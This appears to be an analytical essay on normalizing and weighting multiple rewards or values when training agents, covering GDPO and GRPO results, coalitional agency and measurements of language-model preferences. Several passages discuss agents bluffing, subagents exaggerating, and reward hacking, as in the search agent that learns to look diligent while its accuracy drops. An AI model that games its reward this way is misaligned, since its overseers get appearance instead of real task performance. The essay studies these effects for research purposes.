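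Commenting on *Quadratic voting for the 2018 Review*, Quinn also raised a concern that the mathematics behind quadratic voting assumes each voter strategizes alone, whereas strategy mostly appears where there are factions. Suppose two voters each have a budget of 1 to spend across two decisions, and each cares about a different one. Acting alone, each casts one vote on her own decision. If they cooperate, each can cast 0.71 votes on both decisions, because 0.71² + 0.71² is about 1. Each decision then gets about 1.41 votes instead of 1. Quinn was only about 70% confident in each step of the argument, and thought quadratic voting close to ideal for the case at hand, a friendly online community choosing its best essays.

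Quinn also told Demski that a voting method should ultimately be judged by how good its results are, not by how well it resists strategy. Demski didn't follow the whole argument but came away thinking that range normalization is probably better in practice, because it turns into approval voting when people exaggerate, and approval voting works fairly well. The example gives this some support. If the approved options are *b*, *c* and *d* in the task column and *a*, *b* and *e* in the honesty column, partial disclosure (*b*) wins with two approvals to one for each other option. But *b* is exactly average for honesty, so it could equally well be rejected in that column, and then all five options tie.

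### Values that don't fill in ballots

If a designer writes the utility functions, or the agent has direct access to its own preferences, there is no report to falsify. Exaggeration then matters only if some process makes the values themselves more extreme. Demski suggests that members of a group who can't misreport their preferences have an incentive to change them instead, and compares this to political outrage and black-and-white thinking.

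It is unclear what within a single agent would have this incentive. An agent that judges changes to itself by its current normalized sum has no reason to sharpen its task value. With equal variances, it currently ranks partial disclosure above bluffing, so it would consider a change that led it to bluff a mistake. Self-modification would favor the sharper value only if the part of the agent concerned with the task could act without the agreement of the rest.

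A person could sharpen a value through reflection without meaning to give it more influence. Someone who turns a general dislike of lying into a strict rule against it has replaced a graded value with a two-level one. When values are scaled to equal ranges, this usually gives the value more influence over everyday choices, even if they only wanted a simpler principle.

Training could have a similar effect. Suppose the agent currently discloses part of the truth. If training rewards finishing the task, it might reinforce a sharper task value that leads the agent to bluff, or it might equally reinforce weaker honesty. If training rewards partial disclosure, it would tend to preserve the milder task value. Training therefore favors sharper values only when they produce the behavior it rewards.

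When sharper values do produce exaggeration, Cotton-Barratt's result may offer little protection against it. Training adjusts each value while the others are present, so a value's scores could become adapted to the others' scores without any part of the agent working out a strategy. This is conjecture, as is the assumption that a trained network normalizes its values at all.

### Ngo's case for incentive-compatible procedures

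Richard Ngo, who co-authored the model that equates subagents' utilities with log-probabilities, takes the possibility of strategic subagents more seriously. In 2025, he proposed *coalitional agency*, a theory that treats an agent as a group of subagents that both compete and cooperate. The main obstacle to achieving a goal is often a conflicting goal, so Ngo expects goals that can learn from experience to develop ways of avoiding or winning these conflicts. He thinks this happens in human minds.

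Ngo thinks a weighted sum of utilities is a poor way to combine subagents. An outside observer who could see everyone's utilities could compute the sum, but the subagents have to rely on what the others report, and any of them could lie. Ngo also thinks the sum is too rigid. If Alice and Bob each value cake in proportion to how much they get, maximizing a weighted sum either gives all the cake to one of them or is indifferent to how it is divided. The sum can't include a preference for sharing that neither of them started with.

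Ngo therefore suggests that subagents should agree on an *incentive-compatible* procedure, one in which each does best by following the rules honestly. Simple examples include giving each subagent its own type of decision to make, choosing between subagents at random, and voting between two options. If they agree on a procedure, the subagents also don't have to settle in advance what to do in every situation.

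Ngo's best-known example, "I cut, you choose", shows how hard this standard is to meet. Suppose a cake is half chocolate and half vanilla. The cutter likes both equally and knows that the chooser only likes chocolate. If she puts slightly more than half of the chocolate in one piece and everything else in the other, the chooser takes the first piece and the cutter gets almost three quarters of the cake. As with equal variance, one side can gain by departing from an even-handed rule when it knows the other's preferences.

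For values, Ngo favors a random ballot, which picks each subagent's favorite option with a probability equal to that subagent's share of the vote. Subagents could bargain and move their votes to a compromise. Ngo acknowledges that bargaining brings back the incentive to exaggerate, because a subagent that starts from an extreme position may win larger concessions. Ngo also calls incentive-compatible procedures hard to design and reason about, and the theory vague and tentative.

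One reader objected that merging agents would want a result that couldn't be improved for one without harming another, and that maximizing a weighted sum achieves this. Another pointed out that if Alice and Bob really value cake in proportion to its amount, they should both welcome a deal that gives it all to whoever turns out to be cheaper to supply, since each expects more cake on average. Ngo replied that such a deal encourages both to lie about the costs and gives the loser a reason to back out. This reply is convincing for two separate agents, but applying it to two values in one agent assumes that each value can conceal information and break agreements.

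Shard theorists disagree about whether parts of a mind can gain influence by exaggerating. Some describe human behavior as the outcome of a game in which coalitions of shards keep rival shards from becoming active or forming at all. Even on this account, a single shard may be very simple, perhaps only a routine that a familiar situation triggers. Others doubt that shards in the brain interact in such sophisticated, game-theoretic ways, and think an AI system might preserve its values through a single goal-directed shard.

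Learned components can behave strategically. The networks that Ecoffet and Lehman trained for Nash voting learned to save votes for decisions where more was at stake, but each had its own objective and training. Values inside a single network usually share one training signal, so the experiment doesn't show that they would learn to compete similarly.

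## What happens when separate signals are normalized during learning?

Experiments on normalization in language models rescale the rewards used in training, not the values of the trained model, and a reward's scale is not stored in the trained model. Doubling the honesty reward may make the model more honest, or it may change nothing because the model is already as honest as that reward can make it. In either case, a designer cannot tell from the result how much task value the model would give up for a unit of honesty.

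The arithmetic carries over from training to an agent's choices, so dividing by a small standard deviation has the same effect on the scores of five sampled responses as on the scores of five options. But findings about whether training converges, or which skill a model learns first, apply only to training. The option set also differs, because in training it consists of the model's own responses to one question and changes as the model learns. Once every response to a question gets the maximum honesty reward, that reward no longer varies and has no further effect on training for that question, whereas an agent that is always honest may still care about honesty.

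### Normalizing each reward before adding

GDPO (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization) is a training method that Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA published in January 2026. Like MO-GRPO, it normalizes each reward within the group of responses to a question and then adds the results, using the designer's weights if there are any. It then normalizes these sums across the whole batch of questions. This second normalization divides every sum in the batch by the same number, so it doesn't change how much each reward counts relative to the others. It stops the advantages from growing as the designer adds more rewards, and some runs failed to converge without it.

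The simplest example has two responses and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1, so a response's total is 0, 1 or 2. The table shows the advantages before the batch step:

| Totals of the two responses | GRPO | GRPO without division | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.5, 0.5 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, 0.71 | −1, 1 | −1.41, 1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.5, 0.5 | −0.71, 0.71 |
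| Equal totals | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Liu and colleagues argue that, when compared with a response that earns neither reward, a response that earns both should get a stronger training signal than one that earns only one. GRPO gives the same signal in both cases. GDPO gives twice the signal when the response earns both rewards, but so does GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. All three methods favor the same response in each case and differ only in how much this question counts compared with others in the batch.

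With larger groups, GDPO produces many more distinct advantages than the other two methods. But one of the paper's illustrations of this doesn't work. Suppose two of three responses earn only the first reward and the third earns only the second reward, so that every total is 1. According to the paper, GDPO gives these responses non-zero advantages. But the normalized scores are 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 for the first reward and the opposite for the second, so each response's two scores add up to zero.

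With a fourth response, a difference can appear. Suppose one response earns only the first reward, two earn only the second, and one earns neither. GRPO treats the three successful responses alike. GDPO gives 0.63 to the response with the first reward and 0.37 to each of those with the second, because the first reward was rarer. If a share p of responses earns a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, the standard deviation is about √(p(1 − p)), which is largest when half of them earn it and shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1. GDPO divides by this standard deviation, so it gives a larger scale to rewards that almost no response or almost every response earns.

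### Results on tools, mathematics and code

Liu and colleagues first trained two small Qwen2.5 models to call external tools. A correctness reward ran from −3 to 3, depending on whether the model chose the right tools and filled in their parameters correctly. A format reward was 1 if the output had the required structure and 0 otherwise. The results on a standard tool-calling benchmark are averages over five training runs:

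| Model | Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| | GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| | GRPO without division | 29.3% | 0% |
| | GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3 billion parameters | before training | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| | GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| | GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

GDPO did best on both measures, though its lead was small for the larger model. More strikingly, the small model never learned the format without the division, scoring 0%. One possible reason is that the format reward has only a sixth of the range of the correctness reward. When all the responses to a question are equally correct, they may still differ in format. GRPO's division scales that difference up to full size, while centering alone leaves it small.

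The mathematics experiments used two rewards with the same range. One gave 1 for a correct answer, and the other gave 1 for a response of at most 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Three models trained for 500 steps on competition problems, with 16 responses to each. On AIME, the hardest of the tests, the results were:

| Model | Measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
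| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | correct | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | too long | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | correct | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| | too long | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | correct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |
| | too long | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

Both methods made responses much shorter but reduced accuracy on this test, GDPO by less. On the four easier tests, accuracy mostly held steady or improved. The smallest model did better with GDPO on all four, while the other two models sometimes did slightly better with GRPO. Training the smallest model with GRPO also became unstable. After about 400 steps, its correctness began to fall and its longest responses grew, while with GDPO correctness kept rising and the longest responses kept getting shorter.

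GDPO's success in limiting length follows from how it scales the rewards. Suppose 8 of the 16 responses to a question are correct, and all but one are short enough. The standard deviations are about 0.52 for correctness and 0.25 for length, so a one-point difference in the length reward counts about twice as much as the same difference in correctness. If the overlong response is correct, its advantage before the batch step is 0.97 − 3.75 = −2.78. A short wrong response gets −0.97 + 0.25 = −0.72. The two responses have equal raw totals, but GDPO discourages the correct one almost four times as strongly. This helps to explain why few responses are overlong, but by itself it would suggest lower accuracy. Liu and colleagues attribute the better accuracy to more precise advantages and steadier training.

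The coding experiments trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on 24,000 problems. The first version used one reward for the share of tests that the code passed and another for length. The model trained with GDPO passed 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points more tests than the one trained with GRPO on all four benchmarks, with a similar share of overlong responses. The second version added a reward for code that ran without errors. The two models then passed about the same number of tests, but the GDPO model had fewer overlong responses and fewer bugs.

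Adding the third reward lowered GDPO's pass rate on all four benchmarks, by between 0.2 and 3.3 points, while GRPO's pass rate rose on three of them. The differences are small and may be partly chance, but they are consistent with the effect of giving rewards equal variance, where each added reward reduces the main reward's influence unless the designer raises the main reward's weight.

### Paying for the easy reward only after the hard one

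A designer who cares more about correctness than length might give length a smaller weight. Liu and colleagues kept the weight on correctness at 1 and tried weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 on length. At 0.75 and 0.5, the share of overlong responses on AIME changed by no more than 1.3 points under either method, and it rose clearly only at 0.25.

They explain this by the difference in difficulty between the two rewards. Staying under 4,000 tokens is easy to learn, and the models earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps. Correctness fell during those steps and recovered only later. A smaller weight weakens the push toward short responses, but the model can still learn to stay under the limit. A weight directly sets the exchange rate in a single choice between fixed options, but in training the outcome also depends on how quickly the model can improve on each reward.

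Their remedy is to make the easy reward conditional on the hard one:

length reward = 1 if the response is short enough and correct, and 0 otherwise.

A short wrong answer now earns nothing. With this change, GDPO's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the starting model's 55.4%, while its share of overlong responses rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. GRPO reached 53.3% accuracy, with 29.2% of its responses too long. Changing the weights also had a more predictable effect, as lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of overlong responses.

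A conditional reward can make one value a precondition for counting another, which no exchange rate can do. Suppose the agent in the running example counted task value only if an option scored at least 0.5 on honesty. Bluffing and the usual routine would then total 0, telling all would total r, and partial disclosure would still total 8 + 0.5r. The agent would choose partial disclosure for any r below 16, even one close to zero, whereas with the unconditional sum, it bluffed whenever r was below 4. The designer has replaced a judgment about the values' relative size with one about which comes first, and also has to choose the threshold.

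### When small differences are mostly noise

Rewards often come from a learned model whose scores contain errors. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats such a score as true quality plus noise. If the true quality has variance V and the noise has variance τ², the score's standard deviation is √(V + τ²). Dividing the scores by this standard deviation gives them the same spread for every question, regardless of how much of that spread is noise.

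Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. If the true quality of the responses to one question has a standard deviation of 1, noise makes up about 1% of the variance. If the standard deviation of quality on another question is only 0.05, noise makes up 80%. After division, both questions affect the model equally. Without the division, the advantages on the second question would be about a ninth as large as those on the first.

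To test this, Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 10,000 user prompts, with a learned reward for quality. Leaving out the division raised the model's win rate from 48.7% to 52.6% on a benchmark judged by another language model, and from 61.1% to 68.1% on creative writing prompts. In mathematics, where the reward was an exact check of the answer, the division made little difference.

In the Llama experiment, division magnified the noise on questions where the scores were close together. In the bandit test of MO-GRPO, it instead reduced the influence of the noisiest reward, because that reward also had by far the largest spread. The standard deviation can't be used to tell these cases apart, because it measures total spread and not how much of that spread is noise.

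Li and colleagues also compared two ways of combining a response's quality with its diversity, which they measured as the share of the other responses that differed from it in meaning. The first normalized both scores to equal variance and added them. The second multiplied quality by diversity, so an unusual response gained little if it was poor. Multiplying gave a win rate of 55.2% on the first benchmark, against 53.2% for adding, and the two did about equally well elsewhere. Like the Nash product, multiplying needs no exchange rate between the scores, but the result depends on where each score has its zero.

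If small differences carry little information, another option is to skip the questions that produce them. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) did this in *RAGEN-2* for agents that act over several turns. Their analysis subtracts the mean reward without dividing, so questions whose rewards vary little push the model only weakly toward the task. The other parts of the training objective, which keep the model close to its starting point and its outputs varied, do not weaken. The agent's reasoning can then turn into fluent templates that hardly depend on the question.

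The filter ranks questions by the variance of the reward and trains only on those near the top. With an older algorithm called PPO, it raised a small model's peak success on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, from 12.9% to 28.9%. With GRPO, success rose by 9 points on Sokoban but fell by 3 on a navigation game called FrozenLake. With Dr. GRPO, which leaves out the division, no result changed by more than 1.4 points. The experiment doesn't isolate why the filter helps. The small changes with Dr. GRPO might suggest that it mainly corrects for division, but PPO gained the most and doesn't normalize within groups. The filter also stopped helping in versions of FrozenLake where the agent's moves had highly random results. Variance in reward is then mostly luck, so choosing questions by variance no longer selects informative ones.

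### A tiny reward that takes over

Normalization can also undo a designer's decision to keep a reward small. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained language-model agents on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based world. The agents earned 10 for success and 0 for failure. Because successes were rare at first, they also got a small reward for predicting what they would observe next. At each step, this reward was 0.1 times the improvement in prediction score since the previous step. Gains and losses in the score largely cancel over an episode, so these rewards could never total more than 0.1, a hundredth of the reward for success.

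Even so, every agent that kept this reward under ordinary GRPO collapsed. In the main run with a 4-billion-parameter model, the success rate fell to about 1%, compared with 49.5% without the extra reward. The agents' predictions became perfect, but they used up all 50 steps of each episode without completing the task. The paper's title refers to an old puzzle about why agents that try to minimize surprise don't find a dark room and stay there.

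If every attempt in a group fails, they all get the same task reward and differ only in the small prediction reward. Suppose four failed attempts have prediction scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Multiplying by 0.1 gives rewards of 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08, which GRPO turns into advantages of −1.16, −0.39, 0.39 and 1.16. Multiplying by 0.01 instead gives the same advantages, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which shrinks by the same factor. When the prediction reward supplies most of the spread, its weight therefore has little effect. As behavior becomes more predictable, fewer attempts succeed, so more groups fail entirely.

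Wang confirmed this by trying weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The largest advantages were between 7 and 9 in each case, and every run ended with a success rate of 1% or less. (They can be this large because the software pools all the steps of the four attempts before normalizing.) Other changes to the training gave these results:

| Training with the 4-billion-parameter model | Success near the end of training |
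|---|---|
| No prediction reward | 49.5% |
| Prediction reward, GRPO | 1.0% |
| Prediction reward, GRPO without division | 51.6% |
| No prediction reward, GRPO without division | 52.6% |
| Prediction reward, GRPO, skipping groups where every attempt fails | 39.6% |
| Prediction reward normalized separately, as in GDPO | 31.2% and 42.2% (two runs) |

Leaving out the division prevented the collapse, but the prediction reward still gave no benefit. Once an agent had collapsed, removing the division didn't restore its performance. After the division was removed 70 steps into a collapse, the agent had no successes in any of the next 11 tests.

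The collapse came from normalizing the total, which GDPO avoids. Separate normalization applies the weight after the division, so the weight limits the small reward. But it still magnifies small differences up to that limit, and both runs did worse than training without the prediction reward. In a later test on 140 games, they scored 27.9% and 32.1%, while the baseline averaged 44.1% over three runs. Wang also replaced the predictions with random scores of the same variance. Under ordinary GRPO, success dropped to 23.4%, although the agent could not raise these scores. Many of the other results come from single runs, so small gaps between them are weak evidence, but a fall from 49.5% to 1% is far outside the usual variation.

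The format reward in the tool-calling experiment got the same kind of boost, which was useful there. A model can learn a format completely, and once its responses no longer differ in format, the reward stops affecting learning. Following the format also doesn't prevent the model from calling the right tool. The prediction reward kept varying for much longer, and the easiest way to raise it was to stay in familiar places and do less of the task. Wang proposes judging an extra reward by how long it keeps varying while it dominates the advantages, and by whether an agent can raise it without doing the task. Several rewards that met both conditions slowed learning without causing a collapse, so the conditions are better treated as warning signs than as predictions of failure.

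### Diluting the reward that should lead

Equal variance can also be a problem when no reward is noisy or out of control, because some rewards are supposed to matter more. Suppose the correctness reward has a standard deviation of 0.4, four minor rewards have standard deviations of 0.1 each, and all five are uncorrelated. Correctness accounts for 0.16/(0.16 + 0.04) = 80% of the sum's variance before normalization and 20% after.

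Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, reports this kind of problem with a 4-billion-parameter agent that searches Wikipedia to answer questions. The reward was a plain weighted sum of correctness, a bonus for answers based on the retrieved text, and penalties for using many searches, repeating searches and making invalid tool calls. The agent learned to look diligent, but its answers became less accurate. Between steps 500 and 1,000, the training reward rose to about 0.5 while the share of exactly correct answers on held-out questions fell from about 26.8% to 19.9%.

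Verma's solution resembles the conditional length reward, but with a gradual threshold. If F is the correctness score from 0 to 1, the total is

F + F × σ(F) × (the sum of the other four terms),

where σ is the sigmoid function. The factor in front of the other terms is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 for a half-right one and 0.73 for a fully correct one. A designer can't rely on such a gate if the agent almost never gets anything right, because the other terms then have almost no effect and can't guide it.

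Verma then tried four versions of a method that normalizes each term separately. Verma calls it GDPO, but it is a different variant from NVIDIA's method of the same name. None of the four beat the gated sum. The proposed explanation is that normalization gave correctness no more weight than the penalty for repeated searches. The terms were also correlated. Agents that searched more tended to base their answers on the text but also received a larger penalty, so the normalized terms partly cancelled.

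The evidence for this explanation is weak. One of the four runs crashed, another ran out of memory, and Verma gives no accuracy figures for any of them. The gated agent's scores were also unstable. Its best result on trivia questions was 66.7%, from a test with about 36 questions, and two later tests with 500 questions gave 55.6% and 44.0%. But the arithmetic of dilution doesn't depend on these runs, and GDPO's pass rate fell after NVIDIA's researchers added a third coding reward, which also fits the explanation.

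A designer can correct dilution by setting weights after normalizing. In the invented example, giving correctness a weight of 4 and the other rewards a weight of 1 would restore its 80% share. Normalization then provides only a convenient unit, and the designer still has to decide how much each reward should count.

A reward's spread can be small because somebody chose an unhelpful unit, because the responses barely differ on it, or because the designer wanted it to have little influence. Dividing by the standard deviation corrects for the unit, but it also magnifies trivial differences and overrides the designer's choice. This explains much of why the experiments' results differ. Normalization tended to help when the rewards were reliable and roughly equal in importance, and to hurt when they were noisy, easy to exploit or meant to be minor.

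### People also rescale what they learn

Experiments on human learning show what can happen when a learner rescales rewards separately in each context and later has to compare options across contexts. In *Two sides of the same coin* (2021), Sophie Bavard, Aldo Rustichini and Stefano Palminteri had people choose repeatedly between pairs of symbols and learn from the points they won. A win was worth 10 points in some pairs and 1 point in others. The better symbol in each pair won 75% of the time and the worse one 25%. The symbols therefore averaged 7.5 and 2.5 points in the high-stakes pairs, and 0.75 and 0.25 in the low-stakes pairs.

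The researchers then rearranged the pairs. When people had to choose between the symbol worth 2.5 points, which had been the worse one in its original pair, and the symbol worth 0.75, which had been the better one in its pair, they tended to choose the one worth 0.75. Range normalization within each pair predicts this mistake. If the learner scales each pair's outcomes from 0 to 1, both better symbols end up with a learned value of 0.75 and both worse symbols with 0.25. This scaling removes the information that one pair's outcomes were ten times as large. The mistakes were more common in versions of the task that made the original learning easier.

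Bavard and Palminteri (2023), in *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning*, tested which rule people use. The main alternative to range normalization was *divisive normalization*, which divides each reward by a total or average of the rewards available in that context. Adding a third option of intermediate value to a pair changes the learned value of the best option under the divisive rule, but not under the range rule, because the best and worst outcomes stay the same. People's choices fitted the range rule better, although people valued the intermediate options closer to the worst option than an even scale from 0 to 1 would imply.

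A later study by Anlló, Bavard and colleagues (2024) found the same kind of mistake across 11 countries. Gaia Molinaro and Anne Collins, in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning* (2023), question the rescaling explanation. They argue that people may instead get an extra internal reward for picking the best available option. This would also make the symbol worth 0.75 points seem better than the one worth 2.5, and would explain why people undervalue intermediate options, which never bring that reward.

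## Is any normalization principled for values that were learned?

People who normalize values can have three aims. They may want to report how the values really compare. They may accept the true comparison but want to share influence more fairly than it would. Or they may think no true comparison exists and need some exchange rate to add the values at all. The footnote on development programmes in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* combines the last two aims, because the goods are incommensurable and normalizing would give them "equal consideration".

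A rule can serve one of these aims and fail at another. A reported exchange rate can be wrong, so it needs evidence. Sharing influence fairly among values makes sense only if a value can be entitled to a share. An invented exchange rate is useful only when no better one is available. For learned values, that depends a good deal on whether one agent learned them together.

### Values trained separately

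Suppose a designer trains one component on the task reward alone and another on the honesty reward alone, and later wants to combine them. Multiplying the honesty reward by 1,000 would not have changed the honesty component's best policy, because *a* and *e* would still have tied for the highest score.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) shows how much different kinds of behavior reveal about the reward behind them. Perfectly optimal behavior reveals very little. If a task component always picks *c*, its choices are consistent with any column in which *c* has the highest score, so they don't even show whether partial disclosure is worth 8 or −8. Choices between lotteries reveal more, but they still don't determine the unit, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

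This ambiguity is often harmless. Skalse and colleagues point out that it doesn't matter if every reward that fits the data gives the same result in the intended use. Someone who only wants the most honest policy can record honesty on any scale. But the scale matters when the two rewards are added, since recording honesty in thousandths changed the best policy from bluffing to telling all.

There is an exception for behavior that is partly random. In a common model, called Boltzmann rationality, the probability of an option is proportional to

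exp(β × value of the option),

where a higher β means more consistent choices. Skalse and colleagues prove that if we know β, this kind of behavior does fix the scale of the reward. With β = 1, a task component choosing between *b* and *c*, which score 8 and 10, picks *c* 88% of the time. If all its scores were twice as large, it would pick *c* 98% of the time.

But the observer sees only the product of β and the value. Doubled scores with β = 0.5 would produce the original 88%. Comparing two components this way assumes that they have the same β, and separate training gives no reason to expect that. Suppose the honesty component at first picks *a* over *b* 62% of the time, which with β = 1 matches its gap of 0.5. After more training on the same reward, it picks *a* 98% of the time. If we still assume β = 1, the gap has grown to 4 and r has risen from 1 to 8, so the combined agent would switch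 from bluffing to partial disclosure, even though the component is only pursuing the same reward more reliably. Skalse and colleagues also warn that their result relies "very heavily" on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data.

There is probably no true exchange rate between separately trained components, so the designer has to choose one. She may not need a normalization rule, because she can look at what each rate would lead the agent to do. If she thinks partial disclosure is right in the example, she should set r between 4 and 16.

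### What an agent's trade-offs reveal

A single agent that already acts on both values is different, because its choices show how it trades one against the other. If it picks *b* from the five options, r is between 4 and 16. If it picks *c* when only *a* and *c* are available, r must be below 10, because *a* totals r and *c* totals 10.

We can narrow this further by offering the agent a choice between telling all and a lottery that gives *c* with probability p and *d* otherwise. The lottery has an expected total of 10p + 7(1 − p) = 7 + 3p. If the agent is indifferent when p = 1/2, then r is 8.5. The same method gave the traveller's utility for Bangkok, but here the whole agent is choosing, so we can use its choices to compare the two columns.

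*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this idea to models that trade off material payoffs, environmental benefits and inequality. A model's exchange rate for the environment is the number of material tokens that one environmental unit is worth to it. The model's choices determine these rates but not the common factor that multiplies all the weights, so the paper sets the weights to sum to one.

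The paper does not divide the utilities in each scenario by their range, because this would change how much the scenarios count relative to each other and erase information about how strong the preferences are. Normalizing causes the same problem in the running example. If the agent's own r is 8.5, equal ranges would replace it with 18, and the agent would tell all instead of disclosing part of the truth. Equal variances would replace it with 14.8. The agent would still pick *b* from the full list, but it would switch to *a* if only *a* and *c* were available. Both figures are wrong as reports of how the agent's values compare. A designer might still want to impose one of them, but she would be changing the agent's values and would need a reason to do so.

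This argument assumes that the agent adds its values. An agent that counts task value only when honesty is at least 0.5, as the conditional rewards in the previous section do, would also pick *b* for any r below 16. We could test for this by offering a bluff worth 100 units of task value, which an agent that adds with r = 8.5 would take and an agent with the threshold would refuse. If the agent has a threshold, neither a single exchange rate nor any normalized sum describes it correctly.

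The argument also assumes that we know the two columns, the honesty and task scores. We can infer only totals from choices, and for r = 8.5 these are 8.5, 12.25, 10, 7 and 0.5. Partial disclosure would have the same total if it scored 0.6 on honesty and 7.15 on task. With tokens and environmental units, the experimenter can read the amounts from each option's description, but somebody has to judge how honest partial disclosure is, and the inferred rate depends on that judgment. Normalization has the same problem because it starts from the same columns.

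### Exchange rates that vary with context

Learned values may not trade off against each other at one fixed rate. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model's preferences depend on its task. They asked five models to choose between pairs of options, either with no surrounding task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. The models could reason for up to 768 tokens before choosing. Across more than 1.2 million choices, changing the task affected the models' preferences far more than rewording the question or changing the sampling temperature.

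In one part of the study, the models chose between 50 outcomes. The broad ordering of different kinds of outcome was stable across tasks, but the exchange rates between outcomes, such as how many lives in one region equal one life in another, changed by a median factor of 2.47.

In the example, if r starts anywhere between 4 and 16, a shift of that size in at least one direction would change the agent's choice. Multiplying r by 2.47 takes it above 16 if it started above about 6.5, and dividing it by 2.47 takes it below 4 if it started below about 9.9.

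The plain question, with no task around it, seems to be one more context that can bias a model's choices, so its answers are not clearly the model's real preferences. In a second experiment by Trhlik and colleagues, five models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as which has the more interesting culture or the higher life expectancy. Each of 300 tests compared two contexts for one model and one trait, and the choices differed significantly in 37% of them. All five models leaned further toward the Global North under the plain question than they did on average across contexts.

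If r varies in this way, other agents can exploit it. Suppose r is 5 when the agent writes video scripts and 15 when it writes news. In the first context, it would give up one unit of honesty to gain 6 units on the task. In the second, it would give up 14 units on the task to get the unit of honesty back. It ends up as honest as before and 8 units worse off on the task. An agent that noticed this would have some reason to settle on a single rate, but it couldn't work out which one from its past choices.

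One reply is that honesty in a news article and honesty in a video script are different goods. A journalist may reasonably care more about accuracy at work than in a wedding toast, and nobody can exploit that difference by trading one for the other, because the honesty she gives up in one setting is not the same good as the honesty she gains in the other. This seems right for some of the variation, but it is less convincing for how many lives in one region equal a life in another, which shouldn't depend on whether the model is writing for Reddit.

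Context-dependence therefore weakens the argument from trade-offs, but it doesn't justify normalization. Each context still has its own rate, which is zero wherever the honesty shard is inactive, and a normalized rate would be wrong for most contexts. A rule could be useful to an agent that wants one rate for all contexts, but the agent could instead average its own rates. That average would at least be based on what the agent cares about, which the spread of scores over a list of options doesn't measure.

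### Units that a model might supply

A better justification for adding would be a unit that comes from the model itself. One candidate is the randomness of its choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, ranging from receiving a kayak to a fall in global poverty, and asked which they preferred. They put each question in both orders and usually sampled ten answers. They then fitted a *Thurstonian* model, in which the utility of an outcome x varies from one question to the next around a mean μₓ with a standard deviation σₓ. The probability of choosing x over y is

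Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ converts a number into a probability using the normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model chooses x 84% of the time.

The fit was good, especially for larger models. The largest ones had circular preferences in fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes. But multiplying all the means and standard deviations by 1,000 leaves every probability the same, so the scale of the values has meaning only relative to the noise in the model's choices.

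A noise unit works as a common scale only when the questions mix different kinds of outcome, as they did in this study. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) instead fits four separate sets of utilities for each of seven models, one each for religions, animals, countries and policies. The utilities predict new choices within each domain with a mean accuracy of 94.4%, so each ranking is coherent, but that accuracy doesn't show how a one-unit gap between two animals compares with a one-unit gap between two policies. To find out, we would have to ask the model to choose between animals and policies, and its answers would give the exchange rate without normalization.

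Mazeika and colleagues did calculate exchange rates. For each good X, they fitted the utility of N units with the curve

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b,

and looked for amounts of two goods with equal utility. For GPT-4o, about ten lives in the United States came out equal to one in Japan. If the two curves have the same slope a, the exchange rate is e raised to the power of (difference in b)/a, so small changes in fitted utility can produce large changes in the rate. With a = 1, a difference of 2.3 gives a rate of 10, and a difference of 1.4 gives a rate of about 4. With a = 0.3, a change of only 0.27 would shift the rate by a factor of 2.47. This may be part of the reason why Trhlik and colleagues found stable rankings but unstable rates.

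Mazeika and colleagues had found that the utilities they measured were stable across seven languages, different wordings and long stretches of unrelated software logs. Those changes either leave the model's task the same or add text irrelevant to the choice, so the two sets of results are compatible.

The single-letter answers in these studies are also an imperfect guide to how models act. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models that Mazeika and colleagues tested named their highest-utility option a little over 60% of the time. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) cites a study in which Zhou and Ackerman tried to use models' preferences as incentives for better work, with no reliable effect. It also cites a study that found only moderate coherence in what models actually choose. An exchange rate measured by questionnaire may therefore differ from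 the one the agent uses when deciding whether to bluff.

Another candidate is the *logit*, the raw score a language model computes for each possible next token before softmax turns these scores into probabilities. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) observes that when a model must answer with a single token, its choice rule is exactly what economists call conditional logit, so the logits of the answer labels can serve as utilities. To check the method, the researchers trained a model to have a known attitude to risk and recovered it accurately from the model's choices on menus it had not seen. They leave open whether such preferences persist when a model deliberates first. The scale has a fixed meaning, since a gap of one logit always means odds of about 2.7 to 1 at the standard temperature. But the logits give the value of each whole option, with task and honesty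 already combined, so only someone who knows the two columns can work out r from them.

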